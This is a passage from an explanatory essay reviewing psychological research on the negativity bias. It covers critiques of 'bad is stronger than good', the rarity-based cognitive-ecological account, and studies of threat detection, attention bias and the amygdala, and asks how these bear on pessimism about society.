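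| All kinds in random order | 2.28 and 2.14 (no reliable difference) | 2.33 and 1.79 (d = 0.26) |
| One kind at a time | 1.44 and 2.16 (d = −0.31) | 1.65 and 1.18 (d = 0.23) |

Threatening pictures produced a larger response than thrilling ones in all three arrangements. Their advantage over pictures of babies and couples was small in one arrangement, absent in another and reversed in the third. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that babies and partners, like threats, bear on survival and reproduction, whereas thrills such as ski-jumping do not. They are less sure why the difference was largest when emotional pictures were scattered among neutral ones, because that was also the only arrangement in which participants had to press a button.

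A sceptic can conclude that Ito and colleagues found a bias because their pleasant pictures, such as a Ferrari, mattered less to people than their unpleasant ones, such as a gun. A defender can answer that choosing pleasant pictures for how strongly they move people cancels out the difference researchers want to measure. Settling this would require a measure of how much a picture matters that doesn't depend on people's responses to it.

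### Jennifer Corns's case against the general principle

In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that "bad is stronger than good" is too unclear for any evidence to support or refute, and that psychologists should abandon the claim.

Corns objects partly to the word "stronger", which Baumeister and colleagues define as having larger, more consistent, more multifaceted or more lasting effects. An effect can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, since a brief shock may affect many parts of a person's life and a mild annoyance may last for years. Corns also finds more than a dozen further measures in their review, some of which contradict each other. The review counts both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs of its strength, for example, and with criteria this loose, almost any difference can be counted as support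 for the claim that bad is stronger.

"Good" and "bad" are also hard to define. A colleague's detailed criticism of a draft is unpleasant to read but improves the draft, so reading it could count as a good experience or a bad one. Researchers also use "bad" for both events and feelings, although a person can feel good about a harmful event. Until they say which they mean, they cannot match a good thing and a bad thing for size, and if the bad thing has more effect, a critic can always say that it was bigger.

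Corns also argues that many of the findings could have causes other than badness itself. Bad events are often less expected than good ones, and a few are momentous. Baumeister and colleagues say that psychological trauma has no positive opposite, and they take this as evidence for their principle. Corns replies that without an opposite there is nothing to compare trauma with, and that a momentous event would have large effects whether it was good or bad. She also suggests that epiphanies might be an opposite. In one study from the review, students who wrote about traumatic experiences later had better health if they had used more negative words. Corns suspects that negative words helped because they suited the subject.

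She doesn't deny that good and bad may have different effects in particular cases. She keeps nine narrower hypotheses as candidates for testing:

- Compared with pleasant feelings, unpleasant ones hold more attention, take longer to process, or help people learn more effectively.
- Compared with events a person judges good, events the person judges bad get more thought, are easier to remember, or are easier to learn about.
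- The same three things hold for events that really harm a person, compared with events that really benefit them.

Corns does not claim that any of these is true, and she would test the explanations that don't involve good and bad feelings first.

Her argument seriously weakens the idea of a single psychological law. It does much less damage to a study that fixes its measure and comparison in advance, as the one on British and German incomes did. It also doesn't refute Rozin and Royzman's four effects, which are more precise than the phrase "the negativity bias". But advocates can no longer explain pessimism just by invoking that phrase. None of Corns's nine hypotheses is about forecasts. People who think more about bad events may well expect more of them, but that link needs its own evidence.

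### Baumeister's reply

In *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, an interview for *The Psychologist*, Farsides (2020) put Corns's questions to Roy Baumeister. Baumeister answered that good and bad are too basic to define in simpler terms, but that this rarely matters in practice, because the brain classifies almost anything as one or the other in under half a second. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because we can feel a flash of displeasure at a colleague's criticism without knowing whether the criticism was bad overall.

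He is more convincing about size. In one experiment, some children received a marble for each correct answer and others lost a marble for each wrong one, so the same number of marbles was at stake. In another, teachers could earn the same bonus for the same improvement in their students' results, but some received it in advance and had to repay it if the students fell short. Designs like these bring the good and bad outcomes much closer to equal, but they work only for things a researcher can hand out and take back.

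Farsides also asked whether the underlying studies could be trusted, given how many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate. Baumeister replied that if the pattern were due to chance, just as many studies would show that good is stronger. This argument is fair only if researchers publish and interpret both kinds of result in the same way, and Corns complains that they interpret opposite results as support for the same conclusion. Baumeister added that he had hoped for exceptions, but that researchers who look for them never seem to find any. Yet the experiments with small sums of money had already produced a narrow exception of the kind he hoped for, and Hilgard and colleagues had found another with their blocks of affiliative pictures.

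Baumeister doesn't think the bias makes people miserable. He told Farsides that the power of bad is "not a sentence of doom" and that life is mostly good. The 2001 review explains that good events can outweigh bad ones by outnumbering them. It cites the marriage researcher John Gottman's rule that a relationship needs at least five good interactions for every bad one. That ratio cannot show how strong the bias is, because a typical quarrel may be a larger event than a typical kindness. But even if each bad event did count as much as five good ones, a day with ten good events and one bad one would still be good on balance, by ten to five. If prosperity brings more good events and fewer bad ones, a bias of constant strength should leave people feeling better over time, so it cannot by itself explain why they would grow gloomier.

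### Differences between people

A group can show a negativity bias on average even when many of its members lean the other way. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015) studied how people judge something new that resembles both things they like and things they dislike. Some people gave more weight to the resemblance to bad things and others to the resemblance to good things, and this tendency predicted their judgements in quite different areas. Pietri, Fazio and Shook describe related work by Catherine Norris and colleagues, who found that people's individual levels of negativity bias and positivity offset predicted how they learned good and bad information without trying to.

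Another way to measure the difference is to show people a surprised face, which could be a reaction to seeing a car crash or finding a $100 bill. Neta (2026) reports in *Facing Ambiguity* that some people usually read such faces as negative and others as positive, and that they show the same leaning with ambiguous scenes and words. The leaning is fairly stable. In a small sample, scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.72, although a larger set of data collected over several months gave only 0.46. The leaning differs somewhat from negativity bias, because a person could read ambiguous faces as negative and still react equally to clear gains and clear losses.

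Neta argues that nearly everyone first reacts negatively to ambiguity and that some people then overcome this reaction. When people use a mouse to choose an answer, the cursor tends to drift towards "negative" first, even on trials where they finally choose "positive". Telling people to wait before answering makes their answers more positive. A first reaction that fades so quickly is a poor explanation for considered opinions about the state of the country.

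People who lean more towards the negative report more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Children lean further towards the negative than adults, and people become steadily more positive between the ages of 19 and 71. If this leaning also made people pessimistic about their country, older adults should be less pessimistic than younger ones, other things being equal.

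## The rival explanation: bad things stand out because they are rare

Bad things might affect people more than good ones because they happen less often. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach, of the University of Cologne, and colleagues have developed this idea into a "cognitive-ecological" account of negativity bias. It explains the bias by the rarity of bad things and the ordinary workings of attention and memory, without assuming an inherited sensitivity to danger.

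### Why good things are common and alike

The explanation begins with the claims that good events are more common than bad ones and that good things resemble each other more than bad things do.

*A Dual-Force Perspective on Evaluative Conditioning* (Sperlich, 2024) gives several reasons why good experiences are more common than bad ones. People who expect to meet again usually do better by cooperating than by cheating. Rewards and punishments make good behaviour more common and bad behaviour rarer. People also return to cafés they like and avoid the others, so even in a town where half the cafés are bad, most of the meals people eat will be good.

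Weitzel and Unkelbach (2025), in *An Experience-Sampling Study*, tested whether good experiences outnumber bad ones in daily life. Five times a day for five or six days, 453 people reported whether they felt good or bad and described the feeling in their own words. Good feelings were more common across the 9,413 reports. But the study recorded feelings rather than events, so cheerful people living through an even mix of good and bad events could have produced the same result.

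Alves (2016) supports the second claim in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, arguing that most qualities have one good range between two bad ones. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* uses the example of a room, which is comfortable between about 18 and 30°C but can be too hot or too cold. Two comfortable rooms must therefore be fairly similar, while two unpleasant ones can be at opposite extremes. The pattern has exceptions, such as crime, since no country suffers from having too little of it.

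Good qualities also occur together more often than bad ones because they are more common. Suppose 70 per cent of people have a desirable level of emotional stability, 15 per cent have too little and 15 per cent too much, and that the same is true of extraversion. If the two traits are independent, 49 per cent of people are in the good range on both, and 2.25 per cent have any given bad combination, such as too little of both. Sperlich reports this ratio as about 20 to 1. But people can be in a bad range on both traits in four ways, which together cover 9 per cent of people, so the overall ratio is closer to 5 to 1.

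The evidence that bad things are more varied is mixed. Sperlich cites a review of 12 theories of basic emotions, 10 of which list more negative emotions than positive ones. That could partly reflect what psychologists choose to study. Weitzel and Unkelbach found that people described bad feelings in more varied words, but the result depended on the method of analysis.

### How rare events come to dominate an impression

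*Biased evaluations emerge from inferring hidden causes* (Shin and Niv, 2021) proposes a way for rare events to gain extra weight. In this model, people group similar events under one hidden cause, assign unusual events their own causes, and then base their judgments on those causes.

A visitor to a town might meet ten people, of whom eight are friendly, one steals her wallet and one shouts at her. If she scores each good encounter as +1 and each bad one as −1, the average is +0.6. But if she groups the encounters into friendliness, theft and abuse, and gives each kind equal weight, the average is −0.33. The same method would make her judgement too favourable if most people were rude in the same way and a few were kind in different ways.

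Shin and Niv tested their model's predictions in eight experiments. Unkelbach, Koch and Alves welcomed the idea in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* (2021) and argued that bad information really is rarer and more varied than good information. If so, a mixture of good and bad could leave a bad overall impression even if people process both in the same way.

An event can be informative for reasons other than rarity. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments* reports an experiment that separately varied how changeable good and bad outcomes were. People learned more from whichever kind was more informative.

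### Experiments that made good things rare

The most direct test uses evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something neutral because it appears alongside something good or bad. In *Why is there no negativity bias in evaluative conditioning?* (2024), Sperlich and Unkelbach report that bad pairings in their laboratory never had more effect than good ones. They reanalysed data from an earlier meta-analysis of 214 studies, of which 56 had usable results for good pairings and 59 for bad ones. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations for good pairings and 0.40 for bad ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.33).

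They suspected that the cause was a sound experimental practice. Researchers normally show equal numbers of good and bad items, which removes the imbalance found in daily life. If rarity produces the bias, making bad items rare should bring it back, and making good items rare should reverse it.

In the first experiment, people on a university campus spun a wheel of fortune on a screen 120 times. One group won 96 times and the other 24 times. Each result appeared beside one of five coloured shapes. Four shapes always came with the common result and one always came with the rare result. Every shape appeared 24 times, so the shape paired with the rare result was seen as often as the others. Afterwards, people rated the shapes from −2 (not liked at all) to +2 (liked very much).

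The second experiment replaced "You did not win" with "You lost". The third, run online, used the lottery for some people and pictures of cute or ugly animals for others. The last used appealing and unappealing dogs. People in it rated only one shape of each kind, because averaging four ratings might have made the common pairings look weaker.

| Experiment | People analysed | Good result: common | Good result: rare | Bad result: common | Bad result: rare |
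|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or no win | 70 | 0.77 | 1.36 | −0.68 | −0.79 |
| Win or loss | 135 | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| Lottery or animals | 192 | 0.65 | 0.97 | −0.16 | −0.58 |
| Dogs | 189 | 0.36 | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.17 |

In all four experiments, ratings were more extreme when the result was rare, whether it was good or bad. The effect was modest: rarity explained 3 to 10 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The published paper adds a fifth experiment, bringing the total to 785 people.

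These results warrant caution. The researchers excluded about 30 per cent of participants from each of the first two experiments, mostly for poor concentration. They had planned this, but with everyone included the first result just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). Two further experiments, with fewer trials and a different design, found no significant effect. The researchers also tried to vary how diverse the good and bad items were but could not, so these experiments test only the half of the account that concerns frequency.

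Calling the result a negativity bias is also a problem. The term means that bad things have more effect than equally strong good ones, but Sperlich and Unkelbach show that rare bad results had more effect than common bad ones. When good results were common in the dog experiment, ratings were 0.36 above neutral for good pairings and only 0.17 below it for the rare bad one. If people mildly liked any coloured shape to begin with, the bad pairing may still have changed their ratings more. The experiments can't show whether it did, because nobody rated an unpaired shape. The researchers left such shapes out because people's mood, or their guesses about the shapes, might have influenced the ratings.

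Sperlich and Unkelbach later ran experiments on how people judge groups, which is closer to judging a country. *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning* reports a set with 1,200 people, in which pairing one member of a group with something good or bad changed opinions of the group as much as pairing four. Rare bad members had no greater effect than rare good ones. Single members again had a disproportionate influence in *Valence Asymmetries in Group Evaluations*, which reports four experiments with 2,404 people who judged groups of aliens or footballers. If the same is true of countries, a few criminals could damage a country's image as much as many would, but a few heroes could improve it just as much.

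### Evidence that minds also lean towards the good

Several findings are hard to fit with the idea that the mind is generally gloomy. One is the positivity offset, a mild lean towards the good. It is part of John Cacioppo's evaluative space model, in which partly separate systems respond to good and bad things. The usual evolutionary explanation is that an animal with no mild attraction to unfamiliar surroundings would never explore them and would miss food. On this view, evolution produced a mind that is cheerful when little is happening but reacts strongly to serious trouble.

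The offset may also have an ecological cause. If most unfamiliar things in a person's life have turned out well, a mildly favourable guess about the next one is reasonable. So a mild liking for unfamiliar things alone doesn't show whether people inherited the offset or learned it.

Sperlich cites studies that found that more nouns are positive than negative and that people use positive words more often. Unkelbach's group takes this as evidence that good things are more common, though people may also choose positive words to be polite. *The Role of Emotional Valence for the Processing of Facial and Verbal Stimuli* reviews studies in which people recognised positive words faster than negative ones and made the fewest errors with happy faces. Other studies have found that people spot angry faces faster, so the advantage for positive material depends on the task.

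Optimism about one's own future is another exception, which Baumeister and colleagues acknowledged in their review. Some of it may not be a bias. Suppose 10 drivers in every 100 have a 50 per cent chance of a serious accident and the other 90 have a 1 per cent chance. The average risk is 5.9 per cent, so 90 per cent of drivers would be right to say that they are safer than average. To show a bias, researchers must compare each person's estimate with that person's actual risk. The rarity account also doesn't easily explain why people are optimistic about their own future but gloomy about their country, because misfortunes are rare in most people's own lives and should stand out there too.

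Older adults also seem to prefer positive material. The main explanation, socio-emotional selectivity theory, is that people who feel they have less time left care more about emotional satisfaction and less about gathering information. Ng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults' Mental Health*, gave 69 people aged 55 to 95 either two good or two bad news articles about the pandemic. On a scale where 24 was neutral, readers of good news averaged 4.6 points above neutral and readers of bad news averaged 2.26 points below.

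That is weak evidence for an effect of age, because the study had no younger group. The reported p-value of 0.04 also assumes a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The scoring is another problem, because it counted fear as a negative response and wanting to read more as a positive one, so a frightened reader who wanted to read more could score as neutral.

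Ng and colleagues cite two other studies that compare older adults with younger ones. In one, adults of all ages preferred good news about the virus, but older adults did so more strongly. In the other, of 20 younger and 20 older adults, the older group's brains responded less to emotional pictures in general and showed no negativity bias. Ageing may therefore weaken reactions to bad things as well as, or instead of, making good things more attractive.

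### Where the two accounts disagree

If evolution built in a stronger response to bad things, that response should persist even when bad things are as common as good ones, or more common. If rarity causes the bias, the bias should disappear when the two are equally common and reverse when bad things are more common. The conditioning studies fit the rarity explanation better in both cases.

Other evidence fits the rarity explanation less well. Ito and colleagues found larger brain responses to unpleasant pictures although pleasant ones appeared just as often. Sperlich explains similar findings with personality traits by arguing that people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience in which bad traits are rare. She argues that conditioning studies avoid this problem because people have no such experience of the pictures used in them. But that makes Ito's result harder to explain,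 because it also came from pictures. Researchers would need to measure in advance how often people had encountered each kind of item. Otherwise, they could appeal to past experience only when it suited them. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) also reports that people give more weight to negative arguments and stimuli in two different kinds of task.

Disgust is perhaps the best evidence that rarity isn't the only reason bad things stand out. In an experiment that Sperlich describes, Paul Rozin and colleagues dropped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice. People then liked the juice less, and even liked a fresh glass of the same juice less. Dipping a candleholder into the juice had no similar effect, although a candleholder in a drink is surely just as unexpected. Surprise alone therefore can't explain the disgust, though people could have learned it rather than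 inherited it.

If bad things are more varied than good ones, they should be easier to tell apart in memory, and good things should be quicker to recognise and group together. Chicago Booth recounts a 1983 study in which people read a set of sentences and later had to spot new ones. They were better at noticing that "The talented musician canceled the free concert" was new than they were when "staged" replaced "canceled". People also recognise good words faster. A difference in variety could explain both findings, while a general sensitivity to bad things would explain only the better memory for bad sentences.

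Both accounts can be true. Evolution could have made people attentive to anything rare and given them an extra response to a few dangers, such as sources of disease. It could also have favored the cooperation that makes good events common. In *Negativity Bias*, an article for the online magazine In-Mind, Sperlich and Zorn (2026) conclude that neither ecology nor evolution is enough to explain the bias alone.

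But the accounts compete to explain any particular result. Corns criticises psychologists for treating the information carried by bad events as support for a negativity bias, when that information may only create the appearance of one. She cites Kathy Kellermann's argument that if information is what counts, learning that someone is brilliant should affect our impression of them more than learning that they are clumsy. Sperlich and Unkelbach varied only how rare the items were. To separate the two causes, an experiment would also have to vary how much the items matter for survival.

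### What rarity predicts for a safer country

If rare events stand out, each misfortune in a safe country should stand out more than it would in a dangerous one. This could make people pessimistic even if evolution had not given them a bias toward noticing threats.

Information theory lets us roughly quantify this by measuring the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits. If bad events fall from one in five to one in 50, the surprise of each rises from 2.3 bits to 5.6. But there are now a tenth as many, so the total surprise they produce falls by about three-quarters. If surprise determines how much gloom bad events cause, people in a safer country should be less gloomy overall, even though each misfortune is more shocking. Sperlich and Unkelbach's experiments can't be used to check this, because they compared results that made up 20 and 80 per cent of the total, and none rarer.

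Shin and Niv's model leads to a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose the visitor's town improves until 98 people in 100 are friendly, leaving one thief and one person who shouts. The average across all encounters rises from +0.6 to +0.96, but the average across the three kinds of encounter is still −0.33. Her opinion of the town would not improve until theft or abuse disappeared.

Even then, she would think the town as bad as before, not worse. To explain a belief in decline, the rarity account needs a further assumption, such as that people come to count milder things as threats or that their memories of past troubles fade.

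## How people detect threats, and how well

Rarity can explain why a misfortune stands out. Many psychologists think people also inherited a special system for noticing ancient dangers such as snakes and hostile faces. Diamandis and Kotler popularise this idea when they describe the amygdala as an alarm that stays on. The best-known scientific version is the "fear module", which Öhman and Mineka (2001) proposed in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*.

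### The fear module

A module, in this sense, is a part of the mind that does one job and works fairly independently of the rest. Öhman and Mineka think that the fear module began as early mammals' defence against predators, and they give it four features:

- It is selective, responding most readily to things that threatened mammals throughout their evolution.
- It is automatic, so it can start a defensive reaction before a person has consciously seen the danger.
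- It is encapsulated, which means that once it is active, conscious thought can do little to stop it.
- It has its own brain circuit, centred on the amygdala and shared with other mammals.

Öhman and Mineka compare the case for the module to a medical diagnosis. No single sign is enough, since practice, for example, can also make a reaction automatic. But all four signs together would make an evolved system more likely.

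Öhman and his colleagues argue that people react to snakes more readily when already uneasy, but they don't claim that everyone is born afraid of snakes. In the group's early experiments, people sometimes sweated slightly more at pictures of snakes or spiders than at pictures of flowers or houses, and the difference grew sharply once they expected electric shocks.

Encapsulation matters most for pessimism, because an active module can influence conscious thought even though conscious thought has little influence on it. Öhman and Mineka expect this influence to be distorting, and suggest that it produces "exaggerated expectancies of bad outcomes" so that people keep trying to cope. This comes close to explaining pessimism, but it applies only while the module is active.

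### Preparedness

The module builds on an idea from around 1970, when the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution had prepared primates to learn some fears more easily than others. This would explain why phobias of snakes are common and phobias of electric sockets are not, although sockets are now the more familiar danger. Researchers in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland had the phobias of 206 patients rated on a five-point scale for how dangerous the feared object or situation would have been before modern technology, and most scored four or five.

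Öhman and colleagues tested preparedness in 1975 by showing people a picture for eight seconds and then giving them an uncomfortable but not painful shock. Some people saw a threatening picture, such as a snake, and others saw a neutral one, such as a house. The researchers then showed the picture ten more times without shocks and measured sweating. One shock produced a lasting response to a threatening picture, but five did not produce one to a neutral picture. Sweating can also reflect interest or attention, but only the people who had learned to associate a threatening picture with shocks rated it as more frightening afterwards.

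A snake might simply be a more striking picture than a house. To rule that out, a researcher needs a different outcome, such as food, for comparison. If L(a, b) is how well someone learns that a comes before b, preparedness requires both

L(snake, shock) > L(house, shock) and L(snake, food) < L(house, food).

The house must also produce some learning when it comes before food, or it may just be a poor signal for anything.

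Monkeys seem to inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes more than the fear itself. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* describes laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that learned to fear snakes by watching videos of wild monkeys reacting anxiously to them. Three months later, they were just as afraid. Human infants also learn by watching other people's reactions.

In other studies, people saw threatening and neutral pictures followed at random by unpleasant or harmless outcomes, and later overestimated how often the threatening pictures had come with the unpleasant outcomes. This error is unusually relevant to pessimism because it is a distorted belief and not just a cautious action. It doesn't seem to depend on the threat being ancient. Shapouri (2023), in *Ecological Threats to Human Survival*, reviews studies that compared ancient threats with modern ones, such as guns, and reports the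 same error for both.

Those comparisons are the fairest test of preparedness, because snakes and flowers differ in how dangerous they are as well as in their history as threats. Brain imaging gives the theory some support, since ancient threats tend to produce more activity in the older regions beneath the cortex and modern threats more in the cortex. Conditioning experiments, like the one with shocks, are inconclusive. Attention studies tentatively contradict the theory, because people react faster to modern threats.

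Shapouri also found that people rated pictures of technological disasters as more unpleasant than pictures of natural ones. The death toll and the age of the threat would both predict the opposite, because natural disasters kill more people and are much older.

### Finding the snake in the grass

The most famous evidence for fast threat detection comes from visual search. In *Emotion drives attention*, a 2001 paper by Öhman, Flykt and Esteves, people looked at small grids of pictures and decided whether all of them belonged to the same category. They found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes or spiders.

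They also found them about equally fast however many other pictures there were. Someone who checked pictures one at a time, spending 50 milliseconds on each, would reach the odd one after an average of 2.5 checks in a grid of four and five in a grid of nine, so the larger grid would take 125 milliseconds longer. People did take longer in the larger grid to find a flower among snakes, but not to find a snake among flowers, as if the snake stood out from the whole display at once. People who were afraid of snakes but not spiders found snakes faster still.

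Later studies cast doubt on whether people spot snakes quickly because snakes are dangerous. Snakes have an unusual shape, and *Breaking Snake Camouflage* cites a finding that people spot coiled snakes, but not uncoiled ones, faster than flowers. People also spot other coiled objects quickly. Adults and children are especially good at detecting snakes in a striking posture, which could be due to either the shape of the posture or the threat it signals. *Moving spiders do not boost visual search in spider fear* found that people detected snakes faster than neutral targets, but attributes this to appearance, because snakes are visually simpler than spiders and people did not rate them as more frightening.

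The choice of pictures also matters. In *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?*, people found a snake and a gun faster than neutral objects. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three kinds of object in each category instead of one, the advantage disappeared.

*Breaking Snake Camouflage* gives the best answer to the objection that snakes are easier to detect only because of simple visual differences. Its pictures began as random visual noise and gradually became recognisable, with brightness and contrast roughly equal across animals. People still identified snakes more accurately than other animals when the pictures were hard to make out. Soares, Lindström and colleagues also report better detection of snakes under demanding conditions in *The hidden snake in the grass*. Simple visual differences therefore probably don't explain all of the advantage for snakes. The rest could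 come from a visual system that evolved to recognise snakes, without any general sensitivity to danger.

Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) tried a more realistic task in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*. Earlier experiments had usually shown four to nine pictures in a grid, with a threat on at least a third of the trials and often on all. Zsido and colleagues scattered 32 pictures across the screen and told each person what to look for. The target appeared on half of the 300 trials for some people and on a tenth for others.

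In the first experiment, with 115 Hungarian students, those looking for snakes took longer than those looking for rabbits and were no more accurate. In the second, 109 students in New Mexico looked for snakes, rabbits, cockroaches or caterpillars. The snake group was 0.70 standard deviations less accurate than the rabbit group, and was also slower than the cockroach group.

People also missed more targets, including snakes, when the targets were rare. Researchers usually explain such misses as a rise in the response threshold, which is how a good detector should adjust when danger becomes rarer. People therefore don't seem to stay on constant high alert regardless of how common threats are.

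I would not read too much into these experiments, however.

The snakes were pictures, so missing one did no harm. People were also searching for them on purpose, whereas a walker has to notice a snake while thinking about something else.

### Attention in anxious and ordinary people

If people constantly scan for danger, threats should draw their attention even when they aren't looking for any. The usual test is the dot-probe task. Two pictures or words, one threatening and one neutral, appear briefly side by side. A dot then replaces one of them, and the person presses a key to show where it is. Someone whose attention went to the threat will respond faster when the dot replaces it than when the dot replaces the neutral item, and the difference in reaction time is the bias score.

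*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (2007), a meta-analysis by Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues, combined 172 studies that used this task and others. Anxious people were biased towards threat by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The 1,768 people who were not anxious had no detectable bias. This counts against explaining pessimism by a bias that everyone has, since most people in rich countries do not have an anxiety disorder.

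Even the finding about anxious people has weakened. Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification* that the 2007 dot-probe results for patients came from groups averaging fewer than 20 people, while a reliable comparison with healthy people would have taken about 200 participants per study. They gathered scores recorded before treatment in 13 trials of a therapy meant to reduce the bias. Among 1,005 patients, the average bias was 1.8 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. These trials had no healthy comparison groups, but finding no bias at the start was less likely to keep them from being published.

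The task may be at fault. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* tested 9,600 people with different pictures, timings and layouts. No version had an internal reliability above zero, so a person's score on some of the trials didn't predict their score on the rest. The task therefore can't identify who is more biased. It could still detect a shared bias, because individual errors cancel out in an average, but Kruijt and colleagues found almost none. Electrical recordings from the scalp have sometimes picked up an early shift of attention towards threats that didn't show up in reaction times, so a brief bias may exist without much effect on behaviour.

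People also pay more attention to positive words and pictures than to neutral ones. Pool, Brosch and colleagues (2016), in *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli*, combined 243 studies of 9,120 healthy people and found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect was larger when the picture mattered to the person. For pictures of food, it was 0.35 when researchers took account of concerns such as hunger and 0.11 when they didn't.

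Pool and colleagues' results suggest that people pay attention to whatever matters to them at the time. But the comparison was between positive and neutral things, so it doesn't show whether a reward attracts more attention than a threat. A meta-analysis by Reed, Chan and Mikels (2014) confirmed that older adults prefer positive material and found that younger adults favour negative information. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how strong the negativity bias is in the ageing populations of rich countries.

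### What the amygdala does

Some research supports Diamandis and Kotler's idea of an early warning system. Öhman and Mineka argue that a fast, crude detector in the amygdala would miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, and they cite a report of cells in the monkey amygdala that respond specifically to spiders. But other cells there respond to faces, which are often friendly, and recordings from monkeys have also shown amygdala neurons responding to signals of a coming reward. Pool and colleagues say the amygdala strengthens the brain's response to emotional sights in general, which would mean it detects things that matter, whether or not they are dangerous.

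It is also unclear how automatic the amygdala's response is. One theory holds that a rough image reaches the amygdala by a shortcut beneath the cortex, before the brain has finished analysing what the eyes see. If so, people should be able to detect a threat quickly from a blurred picture. *Early posterior negativity in humans to pictures of snakes and spiders* cites some experiments in which they could and others in which fast detection depended on fine detail. Pool and colleagues note a related dispute over whether emotional pictures still have an effect when a difficult task takes up all of a person's attention. Some experiments suggest they don't.

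The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose studies of rats helped make the amygdala famous, now warns against calling it the brain's fear centre. He distinguishes the circuits that detect a threat and prepare the body from the conscious feeling of fear, which he thinks depends on the cortex and on how a person interprets the situation. One therefore cannot infer from a racing heart that someone feels afraid, or from a feeling of dread that the amygdala caused it.

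A recession can't be seen or heard the way a tiger can. A person has to read about it, understand it and imagine losing a job before fearing it, and most of that processing takes place outside the amygdala. This undermines the claim that the amygdala can't tell a recession from a tiger.

### From a fast reaction to a slow judgement

People react to the sight of a snake in less than a second, but a judgement about the country can take years to form and draws on memory, conversation and news. We can therefore learn little about pessimism from fast reactions to snakes unless something connects the two. The link might be anxiety that affects unrelated judgements, or a general belief that the world is dangerous.

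Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of an anxious state in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*. They gave some participants hard arithmetic problems and told them they would later have to give a speech to a panel of judges. A control group expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Reported anxiety rose by 41 per cent in the threatened group and fell by 6 per cent in the control group.

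Everyone then played a game in which televisions and telephones passed along a conveyor belt. Televisions made up 60 per cent of the items in a television factory and 40 per cent in a telephone factory. People watched for as long as they liked and then guessed which factory they were in. They gained points for being in one factory and lost points for being in the other, whatever they guessed. They earned more points for guessing correctly, so wishful or gloomy thinking could only lower their score.

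The two factories were equally likely at the start. Each television multiplied the odds of a television factory by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each telephone divided them by 1.5. After five televisions and three telephones, the odds were 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. An unbiased player would draw the same conclusion whichever factory paid.

The 43 people in the control group leaned towards good news, correctly identifying the good factory 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 72 per cent. Among the 40 threatened people, the figures were 76 and 77 per cent. The researchers' model of the decisions suggested that threat made people move faster towards concluding that the factory was the bad one as evidence came in, rather than making them suspect it from the start.

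This supports part of the popular explanation, because worry about a speech changed an unrelated judgement. But the threatened group lost the control group's optimistic bias without becoming pessimistic, and they were about equally accurate in both factories. If constant alarm had the same effect on opinions about society, it would make people more realistic, although they might seem gloomy compared with more optimistic people.

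*Your worldview might dictate how you perceive neutral faces* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which people who saw the world as dangerous consistently overestimated physical risks and saw strangers as untrustworthy. This worldview predicted their perception of threats better than anxiety or depression did. The finding fits societal pessimism better than the snake studies do because it concerns lasting beliefs about the world, but it doesn't show that those beliefs cause people to see threats. People may instead come to believe the world is dangerous because strangers have treated them badly.

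Nicholas Kerry, a researcher at the University of Vienna, told the psychology news site PsyPost that people usually give almost the same answer about how dangerous the world is when asked again six months later. A violent incident might seem like a freak event to someone who thinks the world is safe, but not to someone who thinks it is dangerous. These beliefs can still change, as they did during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when more Americans came to see the world as dangerous.

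PsyPost (2017) describes a study in which women who saw the world as more dangerous were better at telling genuine smiles from false ones, which suggests that a belief in danger does not always make people less accurate.

How dangerous people seem to think the world is can depend on which dangers a questionnaire emphasises. Researchers had long reported that conservatives see the world as more dangerous than liberals do, but the older questionnaire emphasised dangers that worry conservatives, such as societal decline, over those that worry liberals, such as injustice. *Project debunks the idea that conservatives think the world is more dangerous* (2022) describes work by Jer Clifton, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who studies people's beliefs about the world as a whole. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do conservatives believe in a dangerous world?* (2022) reports that,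 with an improved questionnaire and 5,461 people, the link with conservatism was negligible.

A questionnaire that counts fear of societal decline as belief in a dangerous world can't be used to explain societal pessimism, because it partly measures that pessimism. An international study covered by PsyPost found no consistent relationship between conservatism and sensitivity to threats, and found that liberals and conservatives both felt threatened, but by different things. Even if everyone inherited the same readiness to notice danger, that wouldn't explain why one person worries about immigration and another about the climate.

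## Why safety is slow to be learned

One lion attack is enough to show that a valley has lions. A day without an attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, because most days are quiet even where there are lions.

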